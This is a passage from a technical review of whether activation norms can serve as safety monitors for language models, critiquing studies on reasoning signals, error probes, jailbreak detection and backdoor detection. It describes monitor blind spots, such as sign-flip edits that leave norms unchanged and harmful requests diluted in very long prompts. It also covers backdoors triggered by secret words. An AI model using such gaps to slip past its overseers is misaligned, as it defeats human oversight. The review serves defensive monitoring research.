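Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a larger norm leaves more room for information other than the steered concept. Normalization complicates this explanation, because β doesn't change the proportions of the vector that the next sublayer reads. The benefit must arise when the model adds later updates. Later layers may produce poor updates because the steered state is so unusual, and a larger norm would reduce the influence of those updates. The norm affected how well the model predicted text much more than it affected the concept, which fits the near-chance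 accuracy of the norm-only probes.

### Coordinate sizes and signs

The norm combines thousands of coordinates into one number, so it could lose information in the distribution of their values. In a 2025 forum study, Levinson tested this on six small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. He used sentences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote on ten subjects with twelve attributes, such as "in Japanese" or "in all upper case". For each category and layer, he estimated how often each coordinate value occurred, ignoring which coordinate it came from. He then assigned each new sentence to the category under which its values were most likely.

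Levinson scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of a category's sentences that the method finds with the share of its guesses that are right. A perfect score is 1. Japanese sentences scored very high, and Spanish and upper-case sentences scored moderately high. Many subjects scored between 0.2 and 0.35, a modest result but probably better than guessing at random among ten options.

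He repeated the test with only the extreme values, which number in the tens per layer. This nearly always failed in the two smallest Pythia models, but in the other four models it raised the average F1 by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes. Extreme values in these models therefore vary with the text, which limits how far one can treat them as constants.

This is the best evidence here that activation magnitude carries information about content, but it gives only limited support for a norm monitor. The method used the whole distribution of values, including their signs, and two texts can have the same norm but very different distributions. Token frequency could also explain much of the success, because the easiest categories use Japanese characters and capitalized words, which are much rarer in English training text than ordinary lower-case words. The modest scores for subjects are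 harder to explain this way, although each subject also has its own vocabulary.

In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla ran nearly the opposite test. He kept the sign of each coordinate and discarded its size, so that (−3, 0.5, 4) would become (−1, 1, 1). This gives every hidden state in a model the same norm. He did this to the final hidden state for 200 prompts, then multiplied the result by the unembedding matrix as usual. The table shows how often the expected next token was still the top prediction or among the top five. The last column uses the signs of only the 800 largest coordinates.

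| Model | Top prediction, all signs | Top five, all signs | Top prediction, 800 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 56.5% | 84.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 49.0% | 72.0% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5% | 93.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.5% | 59.5% | 51.5% |

Accuracy was 99.5% to 100% with unchanged hidden states and 0% with randomly rearranged signs. Signs alone therefore keep much of the information about the next token. This makes sense if the prediction depends on direction, because the signs preserve much of a vector's direction. If the coordinates follow a bell curve around zero, replacing them with their signs turns the vector by only about 37 degrees.

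Accuracy rose when Nalagatla dropped the smaller coordinates, so the relative sizes of coordinates also matter. Dividing the final hidden state by its norm changes neither these relative sizes nor the ranking of the tokens. The accuracy lost by keeping only signs therefore comes from distorting the direction, not from discarding the norm.

Nalagatla also flipped signs at a late layer of running models, choosing the coordinates whose signs marked a category of words. The logits of that category's words fell by 5 to 24, depending on the model. Flipping the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect. Flipping signs leaves the coordinates' sizes, and therefore the norm, unchanged, so a monitor that read only the norm at that layer would miss the edit.

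Levinson and Nalagatla studied different tasks and models, so their scores are not directly comparable. Coordinate values without their positions identified the language well but the subject poorly. The signs of the coordinates, together with their positions, often identified the exact next token from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Why an important quantity can say little about content

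A model can depend on a quantity that is useless for monitoring because it is the same for every input. For example, later layers may rely on a coordinate that always has the value 2,500, so setting it to zero could ruin the output. But a monitor can't use that coordinate to distinguish a harmful request from a recipe, because its value is 2,500 for both.

Massive activations come close to this case. Tests by Sun, Chen and colleagues and by Owen and colleagues showed that a model can depend on these values and still work almost equally well when they are replaced with their averages.

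The norm can vary and still play the same role whatever the text is about. It determines how much each later update turns the hidden state, so an unusual norm can disrupt the computation. Rescaling experiments measure this disruption, but they do not show that harmful and harmless texts have different norms before rescaling.

How well a probe can decode information from a hidden state may not show whether that state affects the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the hidden states at an object's position changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from these positions, but replacing the hidden states there no longer affected the answer.

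Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in truthfulness probes on Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features, to compare the features a probe weighted heavily with those that affected the model's output. The two sets overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features in both sets changed the output in up to 27% of cases, while removing the same number of features that were only in the probe's set changed it in 6%.

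*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends that researchers distinguish the information a model represents from the information it uses. For a monitor, the information represented matters most, because a score can be useful even if the model does not use the feature behind it. A norm monitor therefore needs evidence that norms differ between matched harmful and harmless texts. Showing that a model performs worse when researchers change its norms or suppress high-norm states during reasoning does not provide that evidence.

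## Tests of detectors built on the norm

Some studies use the norm to detect reasoning, errors or attacks. They test more directly whether norms differ between the texts a monitor has to tell apart. The most ambitious, *The Tell-Tale Norm*, proposes that the norm measures how intensively a model is reasoning.

### The case for a reasoning signal

The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each layer to look for features linked to reasoning. For each question from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, each model wrote one response with step-by-step reasoning and one that tried to answer directly. The researchers used the term "reasoning features" for the features whose average activation rose most in the step-by-step responses. In the Qwen3 models, both the activation of the top five reasoning features and the norm rose sharply in the last quarter of the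 layers.

A theorem connects the two. Let h̄_think and h̄_non be the average hidden states of the thinking and non-thinking responses, and let Δz_i be the difference in the average activation of feature i. The theorem states that

Σ Δz_i = c √(|h̄_think|² − |h̄_non|²),

where the sum runs over the reasoning features. If the assumptions hold closely, c lies between about 1 and √k, where k is the number of reasoning features active at once. With 25 active features, the same norms are therefore compatible with a fivefold range of activation. The theorem has four main assumptions:

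1. The SAE's feature directions have norm 1 and are nearly at right angles to each other.
2. The SAE reconstructs hidden states accurately.
3. The average thinking state is the sum of a base part and a reasoning part that are nearly at right angles, and the average non-thinking state is almost equal to the base part.
4. Separate sets of features represent the two parts.

The proof is essentially Pythagoras's theorem, since adding a reasoning part at a right angle to the base part raises the squared norm by the square of the reasoning part's norm. In checks on Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B, the base part had a norm of 186.1, the reasoning part had a norm of 116.9, and the cosine between them was 0.057. With these values, the average thinking state would have a norm of about 225, 21% above the base. The square root in the theorem is then 127, close to the reasoning part's true norm of 116.9.

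The researchers also computed Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of raw values. Across the layers of four models, the norm's correlation with reasoning-feature activation was 0.84 to 0.88. Three alternative measures, based on the entropy of the hidden state, the attention weights and the layer's provisional prediction, had correlations between −0.72 and 0.02.

The researchers also used the norm to improve answers by running a layer again when the norm peaked, adding earlier high-norm states to the current one, or choosing the candidate response with the highest norm-based score. Average accuracy rose by 4.51% in relative terms, and by 9.13% on the hardest tasks. For example, repeating layers raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, from 60% to 70%, a relative gain of 16.7%.

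### What the theorem leaves open

Under the third assumption, every difference between the two average states comes from reasoning. But a thinking response also uses different words, usually runs longer and reaches later positions. If the researchers had compared formal with informal writing, the same proof would have linked the norm to formality, provided the assumptions held. Their check of the fourth assumption has a similar weakness. The 668 reasoning features they used reproduced the direction of the difference with a cosine of 0.95, but the researchers had chosen those features because they differed most between the two kinds of response.

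The first assumption is also less secure than it looks. The average overlap between feature directions was only 0.0173, but the proof absorbs the number of features into a constant. If 668 features were equally active and every pair overlapped by 0.0173, the overlaps would contribute 11.5 times as much to the squared norm as the features. Positive and negative overlaps probably cancel each other in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

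The theorem also concerns the norm of an average, while a monitor measures the norms of individual tokens. By the identity from Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, the average squared norm depends on how widely the hidden states spread around their mean as well as on the norm of that mean, so the theorem does not imply that thinking tokens have larger norms.

The paper reports that activation norms at layer 34 of Qwen3-8B were consistently higher during thinking than during direct answers. Depth cannot explain the difference, because all the norms were measured at the same layer. Vocabulary or length could, because the researchers did not match the two kinds of response for either.

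### Correlations across layers

Depth is a much bigger problem for the correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Each data point is a layer, and both quantities rise towards the end of the model. Any two quantities that increase at every layer have a rank correlation of 1, even if they are unrelated, so the layer number itself would score well on this test. Depth may also explain why the alternative measures do badly, since a model's provisional prediction usually becomes more certain in later layers, which lowers its entropy.

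An SAE computes its activations from the hidden state, so larger hidden states tend to produce larger activations. In their plots, the researchers divided each activation by its average in non-thinking responses, which removes much of this effect but not the shared trend with depth. In an appendix, they vary the SAE's size, training and sparsity and report that the late rise in the norm persists. This cannot support a link between the norm and SAE activations, because the norm of a hidden state does not depend on the SAE. A better test would correlate the norm with SAE activations across tokens within one layer.

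Over the last quarter of the layers, the norm also correlated with the entropy of the model's final prediction (0.52 to 0.67), so larger norms went with less certain predictions. This fits poorly with the paper's explanation that important tokens need sharper separation between candidates, and better with confidence neurons, which raise the norm while making predictions less certain. If the norm mainly tracks uncertainty, a monitor could get that information from the output probabilities.

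The researchers also made word clouds of high-norm tokens. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, the largest words included "if", "then", "so", "but" and "not", which they interpret as markers of reasoning. However, they sized each word by its total score over all occurrences, which favours common words. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, the words at layer 75 were mostly mathematical symbols and formatting remnants, and connecting words became prominent only near layer 79. The researchers acknowledge that a token can have a large norm for reasons unrelated to the reasoning features.

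### Suppressing high-norm states

To test whether models depend on their high-norm states, the researchers suppressed those states by multiplying them by 0.1 in the last quarter of the layers. For comparison, they did the same to an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. Each cell in the table lists accuracy for the unchanged model, random suppression and high-norm suppression, with 1% of tokens suppressed in each of these layers. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics, BBH varied reasoning puzzles, and GPQA difficult science questions.

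| Model | GSM8K | BBH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% / 70.6% / 24.9% | 72.8% / 62.3% / 9.4% | 37.1% / 9.0% / 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% / 89.5% / 83.8% | 84.7% / 75.2% / 51.8% | 54.7% / 41.8% / 11.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.1% / 90.3% / 86.1% | 85.3% / 75.4% / 52.8% | 58.8% / 46.8% / 11.4% |
| Llama 8B | 88.3% / 86.1% / 84.9% | 70.5% / 69.1% / 66.6% | 50.5% / 48.6% / 47.6% |
| Llama 70B | 94.3% / 92.3% / 86.3% | 84.8% / 76.4% / 58.6% | 66.9% / 62.5% / 56.9% |

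High-norm suppression did more damage in every case, though the gap was small in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table omits Qwen3-32B because its published random-suppression scores seem to be in the wrong columns. The printed scores would mean that suppression raised its accuracy on BBH from 85.8% to 96.4%.

Multiplying a hidden state by 0.1 moves it by 360 if its norm is 400, but by only 180 if its norm is 200. Vardhan and Teja controlled for this distance, but the suppression experiment did not. The larger distance does not necessarily explain the extra damage, because the edit also makes it easier for later layers to turn a hidden state, and this effect is stronger for small norms. After suppression, the two states have norms of 40 and 20, so a later update of size 20 at a right angle to each would turn the first by 27 degrees and the second by 45 degrees.

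The choice of tokens may matter more. The suppression algorithm does not exempt first tokens, so it could repeatedly target an attention sink. It could also suppress particular kinds of words more often than random selection does. A fairer comparison would suppress ordinary-norm tokens that match the high-norm tokens in vocabulary and position.

The experiment also doesn't establish whether suppression damages reasoning in particular. In one example, a model had to work out how much money three friends shared. With 271 of 2,048 tokens suppressed at random, its text filled with stray characters, but it still reached the correct answer of $120. With 91 high-norm tokens suppressed, its text broke down into fragments. This looks like a general failure to write, and the experiment included no simple language task to distinguish that from a loss of reasoning.

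### Longer responses and fixed thresholds

The response-selection method has a more obvious confound. In the main text, the score for a response is

S = Σ_t Σ_l |h_{l,t}|,

where t runs over the response's tokens and l runs over the layers from one third of the depth to the end. A response of 3,000 tokens with an average norm of 100 scores 2.5 times as much as one of 1,000 tokens with an average norm of 120. Similarly, the total norm on AIME and GPQA was two to three times that on the easier GSM mathematics tasks, which the researchers attribute to longer reasoning.

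A test on Qwen3-4B in the appendices partly addresses this objection. One version of the score counted norm peaks and divided by the number of tokens. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 70.6% for the unmodified model, 73.2% with this version and 73.9% with the plain sum, so most of the gain did not depend on favouring longer responses. However, the researchers did not compare the score with choosing the longest or shortest response. The paper also defines the method inconsistently, as another appendix describes adding up the heights of norm peaks in the last third of the response.

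The ratio of the last-layer norm to the first-layer norm depends less on response length. It was highest on AIME and GPQA and lowest on the two GSM tasks, which suggests a link with difficulty. But the comparison covers only six kinds of task, and they also differ in subject and vocabulary.

The methods normally use an adaptive threshold, which detects norms that are high relative to other tokens in the same response. When the researchers instead fixed the threshold at the average norm on MMLU-Pro, the accuracy of the repeated-layer method on AIME 2024 fell to 23.3%, compared with 70.0% for the adaptive version and 60.0% for the unmodified model. A norm threshold chosen on one kind of text can therefore be badly wrong for another. The adaptive version avoids this problem, but an operator can't use it to detect that a whole response is unusual, because it only compares tokens within that response.

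The methods also reduced performance on tasks that mainly require recall. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 28.8% to between 25.2% and 26.8%. The researchers suggest that the model overanalyses questions it should answer directly. They caution that the norm measures how intensely a model deliberates, and that a high value does not mean the answer is correct.

### The comparison with image classifiers

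The researchers draw on earlier work on image classifiers to explain why important tokens might have large norms. Familiar images tend to produce larger feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, because training rewards a high score for the correct class and a larger vector can increase that score. The researchers argue that language models behave similarly at tokens that are hard to predict or important for reasoning.

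This comparison leaves out the final normalization in language models. Suppose a classifier multiplies its feature vector directly by a weight matrix, and one of two classes has a logit 2 higher than the other. Doubling the vector doubles that lead to 4, which raises the leading class's probability from 88% to 98%. In a language model with a final RMSNorm, doubling the hidden state before the norm leaves the lead at 2 and the probability at 88%.

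The same problem affects the derivation in the paper's appendix. It gives the gradient of the loss L, which shows how a small change in the hidden state would change the loss, as

∂L/∂h = Σ_j (p_j − 1[j = k]) e_j,

where p_j is the predicted probability of token j, e_j is its output vector, k is the correct token, and 1[j = k] is 1 for the correct token and 0 otherwise. This formula holds for the vector after normalization. Before normalization, rescaling the hidden state does not change the loss, so the gradient is at a right angle to the hidden state:

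h · ∂L/∂h = 0.

Training therefore does not directly favor a larger hidden state. It could still enlarge the hidden state indirectly, since adding a vector at a right angle to it also increases its norm, but the appendix does not show that this happens more at important tokens.

### Errors that confidence misses

Detecting errors has a clearer target than detecting reasoning, because researchers can check whether a prediction was right. In *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured each token's loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. He then tested whether linear probes predict this loss better than the model's confidence does, where confidence is the highest probability the model gave any token.

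A probe can seem to detect errors simply because its score follows confidence. Partial correlation removes this shared influence. In Carmichael's version, one converts the probe scores, losses and controls to ranks and uses linear regression to predict the first two from the controls. The partial correlation is the correlation between what remains of the scores and what remains of the losses. With a single control z, it equals

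r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)),

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between two ranked quantities. Suppose probe score and loss have a correlation of 0.55, and their correlations with confidence are −0.5 and −0.7. The partial correlation is (0.55 − 0.35)/√(0.75 × 0.51) = 0.32, so much of the apparent signal came from confidence.

In the smallest GPT-2 model, the probe's correlation with loss was 0.549. It fell to 0.283 after Carmichael controlled for confidence. It was 0.282 after he also controlled for the norm of the hidden state, so the norm explained almost none of the remaining correlation. A third control, the entropy of the prediction, reduced the correlation to 0.196.

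The tiny change from 0.283 to 0.282 does not show that the norm is useless for detecting errors. Carmichael trained the probe to predict whether a token's loss was higher than expected from its confidence and norm, so training already discouraged reliance on the norm. He also added the norm after confidence, so confidence had already accounted for any information the two share.

The norm's own partial correlation with loss was −0.002. This is near zero by construction, because the norm is one of the controls and regressing it on itself leaves essentially nothing to correlate with loss. Carmichael nevertheless lists the result among the failures of simple activation statistics. The sum of squared activations scored −0.010, which is equally uninformative if it uses the same vector, since squaring the norm does not change its rank. A fair test would control only for confidence and, ideally,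 token frequency and position, which Carmichael's standard controls do not include.

In Gemma 3 1B, an untrained probe with random weights had a partial correlation of 0.213 with loss after controlling for confidence and norm. Carmichael attributes this to the geometry of the model's hidden states. A few dominant coordinates could produce this correlation, because almost any weight vector would pick them up. Controlling for the norm may therefore not remove every effect of activation magnitude.

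Trained probes caught some errors that confidence missed. When the probes flagged 20% of cases in question-answering tests, these errors made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors in seven of nine combinations of model and task. The signal's strength varied between models, with a partial correlation of 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B.

### What hidden states add to the output

A stricter test compares hidden states with a baseline of everything an operator can learn from the prompt and the response. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built such a baseline from five kinds of information: the answer itself, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They then measured how much adding a classifier trained on hidden states improved AUROC.

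The models answered two kinds of cybersecurity question, multiple choice and recall. In the recall task, they had to give the catalogue identifier of a described attack technique or software weakness, and an invented identifier counted as an error.

| Model and task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
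| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Hidden states alone had a high AUROC on the recall task but added almost nothing to the baseline, largely because the answer itself was so predictive. In Qwen, the identifier's text alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. Hidden states added more on multiple-choice questions. Llama usually explained its choice, and including its full response in the baseline reduced the hidden states' gain from 0.060 to 0.039.

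Li and colleagues included answer length and vocabulary in their baseline, so these are less likely to explain the remaining gain, although they did not match correct and incorrect answers on either. On multiple-choice questions, they also read every hidden state at the same kind of token, the answer letter.

The study tested whole hidden states, with each coordinate standardized, and did not test the norm separately. A linear classifier cannot compute a norm, so the main analysis could have missed something that the norm would add. But two nonlinear classifiers, which could approximate a norm, did no better on Qwen's multiple-choice answers, with gains of 0.005 and 0.023 compared with 0.029 for the linear classifier.

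### Norm heatmaps for jailbreak prompts

The most direct comparison of norms in harmful and harmless text is in Kadali and Papalexakis's *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026). For each layer and token position, they averaged the norm separately over jailbreak and benign prompts, then plotted the logarithms of the averages as heatmaps. The heatmaps for the two classes looked broadly similar, especially in Llama and Mistral models, but a map of their differences showed small, localized deviations across layers.

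These deviations are weak evidence that a norm monitor would work. Averages do not show how much individual prompts from the two classes overlap, and Kadali and Papalexakis report no AUROC or false-positive rate for the norm. The heatmaps compare the two classes at the same positions, but the researchers do not report matching the prompts for length or vocabulary. Most of the jailbreak prompts told the model to adopt a persona, play a role or ignore its safety rules, so they differed from ordinary requests in wording as well as intent.

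Prompt length could matter even at a fixed position. The researchers describe padding prompts to a common length with filler tokens. If the averages include this padding, the averages at later positions mix real tokens with filler, in proportions that depend on the prompt lengths in each class.

Their detector arranges the hidden states by prompt, position and coordinate, and approximates this three-way table as a sum of 20 simple patterns. A classifier then takes each prompt's weight on each pattern as input. This separated jailbreaks from benign prompts well in all eight models. The detector does not use the norm directly, but if the patterns stay fixed, doubling all of a prompt's hidden states also doubles its weight on every pattern, so norm and prompt length could both contribute to the result.

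### The norm of a change between two models

A different kind of norm detector compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used such a detector as a baseline for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger activates. The five models they tested normally refused harmful requests but complied when the prompt contained the trigger. The baseline uses the norm of the difference between the two models' internal representations:

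|h_tuned − h_base|.

The difference between two hidden states can have a large norm even when both states have the same norm. If both have norm 20 and their directions differ by 60 degrees, the difference also has norm 20. For a given angle, the difference grows with the norm of the hidden states. At 10 degrees, its norm is 3.5 if both states have norm 20 and 35 if both have norm 200.

At a false-positive rate of 2%, the baseline detected 97.4% and 96.5% of triggered prompts in two models, but only 51.8%, 19.8% and 11.5% in the other three. It still did better than BEAT, a detector that uses only the model's inputs and outputs, in four of the five models. Zhong and Raghunathan's own method detected at least 98.7% in every model. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's weights, then monitors the cosine between hidden states and those directions.

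A likely weakness of the difference norm is that it measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's processing, regardless of the purpose. Safety training also changes how a model handles harmful requests, so a large difference does not by itself indicate a backdoor. A specific direction can separate the two effects. In one of the models, a direction derived from the weights distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether the request was harmful or benign.

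The comparison in that case study was relatively well controlled. The benign prompts were rewritten versions of the harmful ones with similar syntax, and the researchers read every hidden state just before the model's response. For probes built from pairs of contrasting sentences, cosines and dot products gave very similar results, so the norm made little difference there. The detection rates for the difference norm come from a looser comparison. The positive cases were harmful requests with triggers, while the false alarm rates came from a broad mix of ordinary conversations, with no reported matching for length or vocabulary.

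### Distance from ordinary text

An operator who has no examples of an attack can instead flag hidden states that lie far from those of ordinary text. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, defined by

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where μ is the average hidden state of a reference set and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of their squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. Suppose the reference set has mean (20, 0) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The hidden states (26, 0) and (20, 1.5) are then both at distance 3, although the first has moved four times as far.

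The effect of the norm therefore depends on the reference set. If the standard deviation of its norms is only 8% of their mean, a harmless new kind of text with norms 24% above the mean lies three standard deviations away and may set off an alarm. If the reference set includes first tokens with very large norms, the detector may instead miss large changes. In the earlier example of one token with norm 2,000 and 99 tokens with norm 20, the standard deviation was 197, so a later token whose norm rose from 20 to 200 would be less than one standard deviation from the mean.

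In research on image classifiers, unfamiliar images tend to have smaller feature norms. A simple distance rule would instead treat inputs with very large norms as unfamiliar, because distance from a reference set eventually grows with the norm. An operator therefore can't assume that a large norm means the text is unfamiliar, or that a small one means it is safe.

Zhong and Raghunathan's method is also an anomaly detector, but it uses cosines instead of distances. It records the lowest and highest cosine seen so far for each monitored direction, and flags a conversation if any token's cosine falls outside that range. For the backdoored models, its false-positive rate stayed below 0.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that differs in format from the conversations used to set the ranges. This suggests that subject and style can change somewhat without causing many false positives.

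Vocabulary still affected detection. In one model with a different kind of backdoor, the method flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the model responded. The triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the reference conversations, so the researchers think the detector had learned to treat them as normal. Detection improved greatly when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

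The false-alarm rate of such a detector has an upper bound. If n harmless conversations arrive in random order, the newest has a 1/n chance of containing the highest value so far along a given direction and the same chance of containing the lowest. With t monitored directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. The method monitors 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 in a 32-layer model, so the bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 harmless conversations. A monitor that tracked only the range of the norm at one layer would need 200. The bound applies only if new conversations resemble the old ones. If users start to submit longer documents, false alarms can rise even if the norms of individual tokens follow the same distribution as before, because each document contains more tokens that could fall outside the range.

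## How the norm enters probe scores

The norm affects the scores of most safety probes, even though they are not designed to measure it. This is because a raw projection grows with the norm at each token, and the monitor then combines scores from tokens whose norms can differ a hundredfold.

### One large token and four pooling rules

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, all at a cosine of 0.05 to a probe with |w| = 1 and b = 0. The first token has norm 2,000, much as a start marker can in a Llama model, and the other 99 have norm 20. The first token scores 100 and each of the others scores 1, so the mean is

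(100 + 99 × 1)/100 = 1.99.

A single high-norm token has doubled the mean score, which would be 1 if every token had norm 20. The maximum score is 100, and it would stay at 100 even if a dangerous phrase later in the text scored 50. The last token scores 1.

The mean also depends on the length of the text, because the large token makes up a smaller share of the average when there are more tokens. The table shows the calculation for three lengths, first with the original cosine and then with the large token's cosine set to −0.05.

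| Tokens in the text | Mean | Maximum | Last token | Mean, large token at −0.05 | Maximum, large token at −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9 | 100 | 1 | −9.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 100 | 1 | −0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 100 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |

The ordinary tokens score 1 in every case. Short texts have higher mean scores than long ones if the large token's cosine is positive, and lower mean scores if it is negative.

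Training may not remove this effect. When every text starts with the same marker, the marker's hidden state is always the same because no tokens come before it. Its score is therefore a constant c, which adds c/n to the mean of a text with n tokens. If the training texts have similar lengths, c/n is nearly the same for all of them and the probe's constant b can cancel it, so reducing c would barely improve the fit. In the example, c/n is 1 for a text of 100 tokens but 0.001 for one of 100,000. A probe trained on the short texts would score long documents about 1 too low, whatever they contained.

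Training creates more pressure to correct the problem when a probe takes the maximum token score. As long as the marker scores highest, every text gets the same score and the probe can't tell them apart. Massive activations stay in fixed coordinates, so small weights on those coordinates would be enough to correct this.

Attention pooling uses a second learned vector, the query q, to determine how much each token counts. It weights each token's score by exp(q·h) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens, so a token's norm affects both its score and its weight. Suppose q has norm 1. If its cosine with every token is 0.05, the large token gets practically all the weight and the pooled score is 100. If its cosine with the large token is −0.05 instead, that token gets almost no weight and the pooled score is 1.

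Doubling every norm leaves the ranking of texts by mean score unchanged, but with attention pooling it also shifts weight between tokens, which can change the ranking. For example, two tokens with q·h equal to 1 and 2 get weights of 27% and 73%. After doubling, the weights are 12% and 88%.

### Which tokens the probes read

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes that read unnormalized hidden states. Attention pooling had the highest average AUROC on the development datasets, slightly ahead of the plain mean and an average weighted by the probe's own scores. The score-weighted average did slightly better on the test datasets. The single highest score and the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens worked well mainly on the medical dialogues.

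Large norms probably did not dominate these probes, but the evidence from these results is indirect, because the researchers did not test the probes on hidden states divided by their norms. If a constant start marker had set the maximum in every text, the maximum probe would have had an AUROC of 0.5, so training must have avoided this. Plain mean and attention pooling also performed about equally well, although a token with a large norm can affect them very differently.

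Single words could still cause false alarms. The attention probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". The word's meaning is enough to explain this, but a large norm at that token could add to the effect. The probe also made the opposite error on a message that mentioned a signal jammer. The word "jammer" scored high, but the probe gave most weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the message as low-stakes.

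Some designs leave out the tokens most likely to have extreme norms. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built similar high-stakes probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but excluded the chat template, the fixed markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. These markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both classes, so they diluted the average. Excluding them should also exclude the start marker, the first token, which has a very large norm in this model. For deception, they scored only the assistant's reply, which never includes the first token of the conversation.

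A probe that reads only the last token also avoids the first one. If the last token belongs to the chat template, it is the same in every prompt, so its frequency cannot separate the classes. By contrast, the pooling formulas of Kramár and colleagues use every token in the prompt, including the first.

### Failures on longer prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, which they made by adding whole code repositories to a request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They had chosen each probe's threshold using other data, mostly short prompts. In the table, a "head" is one of several scoring vectors whose results the probe adds together.

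| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Maximum for each head | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum for each head, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest attention average over 10 tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |

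Dilution alone could explain the missed attacks. A harmful request of 500 tokens is 0.06% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the mean. Dilution also affects attention pooling. If q·h is 8 higher for one harmful token than for every other token, that token gets 75% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt but 0.3% in a 900,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but in their results the attention probe raised no false alarms and missed most attacks.

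Maximum pooling can cause false alarms without unusual norms, because a longer prompt provides more chances for a high score. Increasing the number of heads to 20 raised the false-alarm rate from 7.76% to 82.14%, even though the probes read the same hidden states. The norms therefore cannot explain the difference on their own, although these probes also varied a lot between training runs.

The norm could still have contributed in two ways. If Gemini's first token has a large norm, its effect on the mean would almost disappear in long prompts, which would shift every score. Long prompts also contain more full stops and line breaks, where some models have massive activations that a maximum over tokens could pick up. Kramár and colleagues do not report Gemini's norms. They also measured errors at a fixed threshold, which can't show whether all the scores shifted or the probe became worse at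 ranking prompts. An AUROC for the long prompts alone could show this.

The attention and maximum probes first pass each hidden state through a small network, but the output still scales with the norm. The network uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and its published formula adds no constants, so multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the output by 10.

One of the better designs begins with LayerNorm. It came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The probe missed 4.76% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.72% of long harmless prompts. The design also changed the pooling and the training penalties, so these rates don't show that LayerNorm helped. An earlier AlphaEvolve probe, which the researchers describe only as a maximum for each head followed by a learned weighting, missed 7.79% and raised false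 alarms on 1.11%. AlphaEvolve also used some long prompts to choose between programs, which gave both probes an advantage over those developed only on short text.

### New kinds of text

Real use can differ from training in ways other than length. Bajwa and Poesio compared five probes on familiar and unfamiliar text. Two used the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes as the weight vector, without standardization. The other three used logistic regression, which fits a weight vector to the labelled examples. Of these, the last-token and mean versions used standardized hidden states. The table gives AUROCs, with the familiar test set first for each behaviour.

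| Test set | Difference, last token | Difference, mean | Logistic, last token | Logistic, mean | Logistic, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, familiar | 0.885 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| High-stakes, real conversations | 0.687 | 0.737 | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy, familiar | 0.976 | 0.928 | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |
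| Deception, familiar | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Deception, identical replies | 0.959 | 0.992 | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
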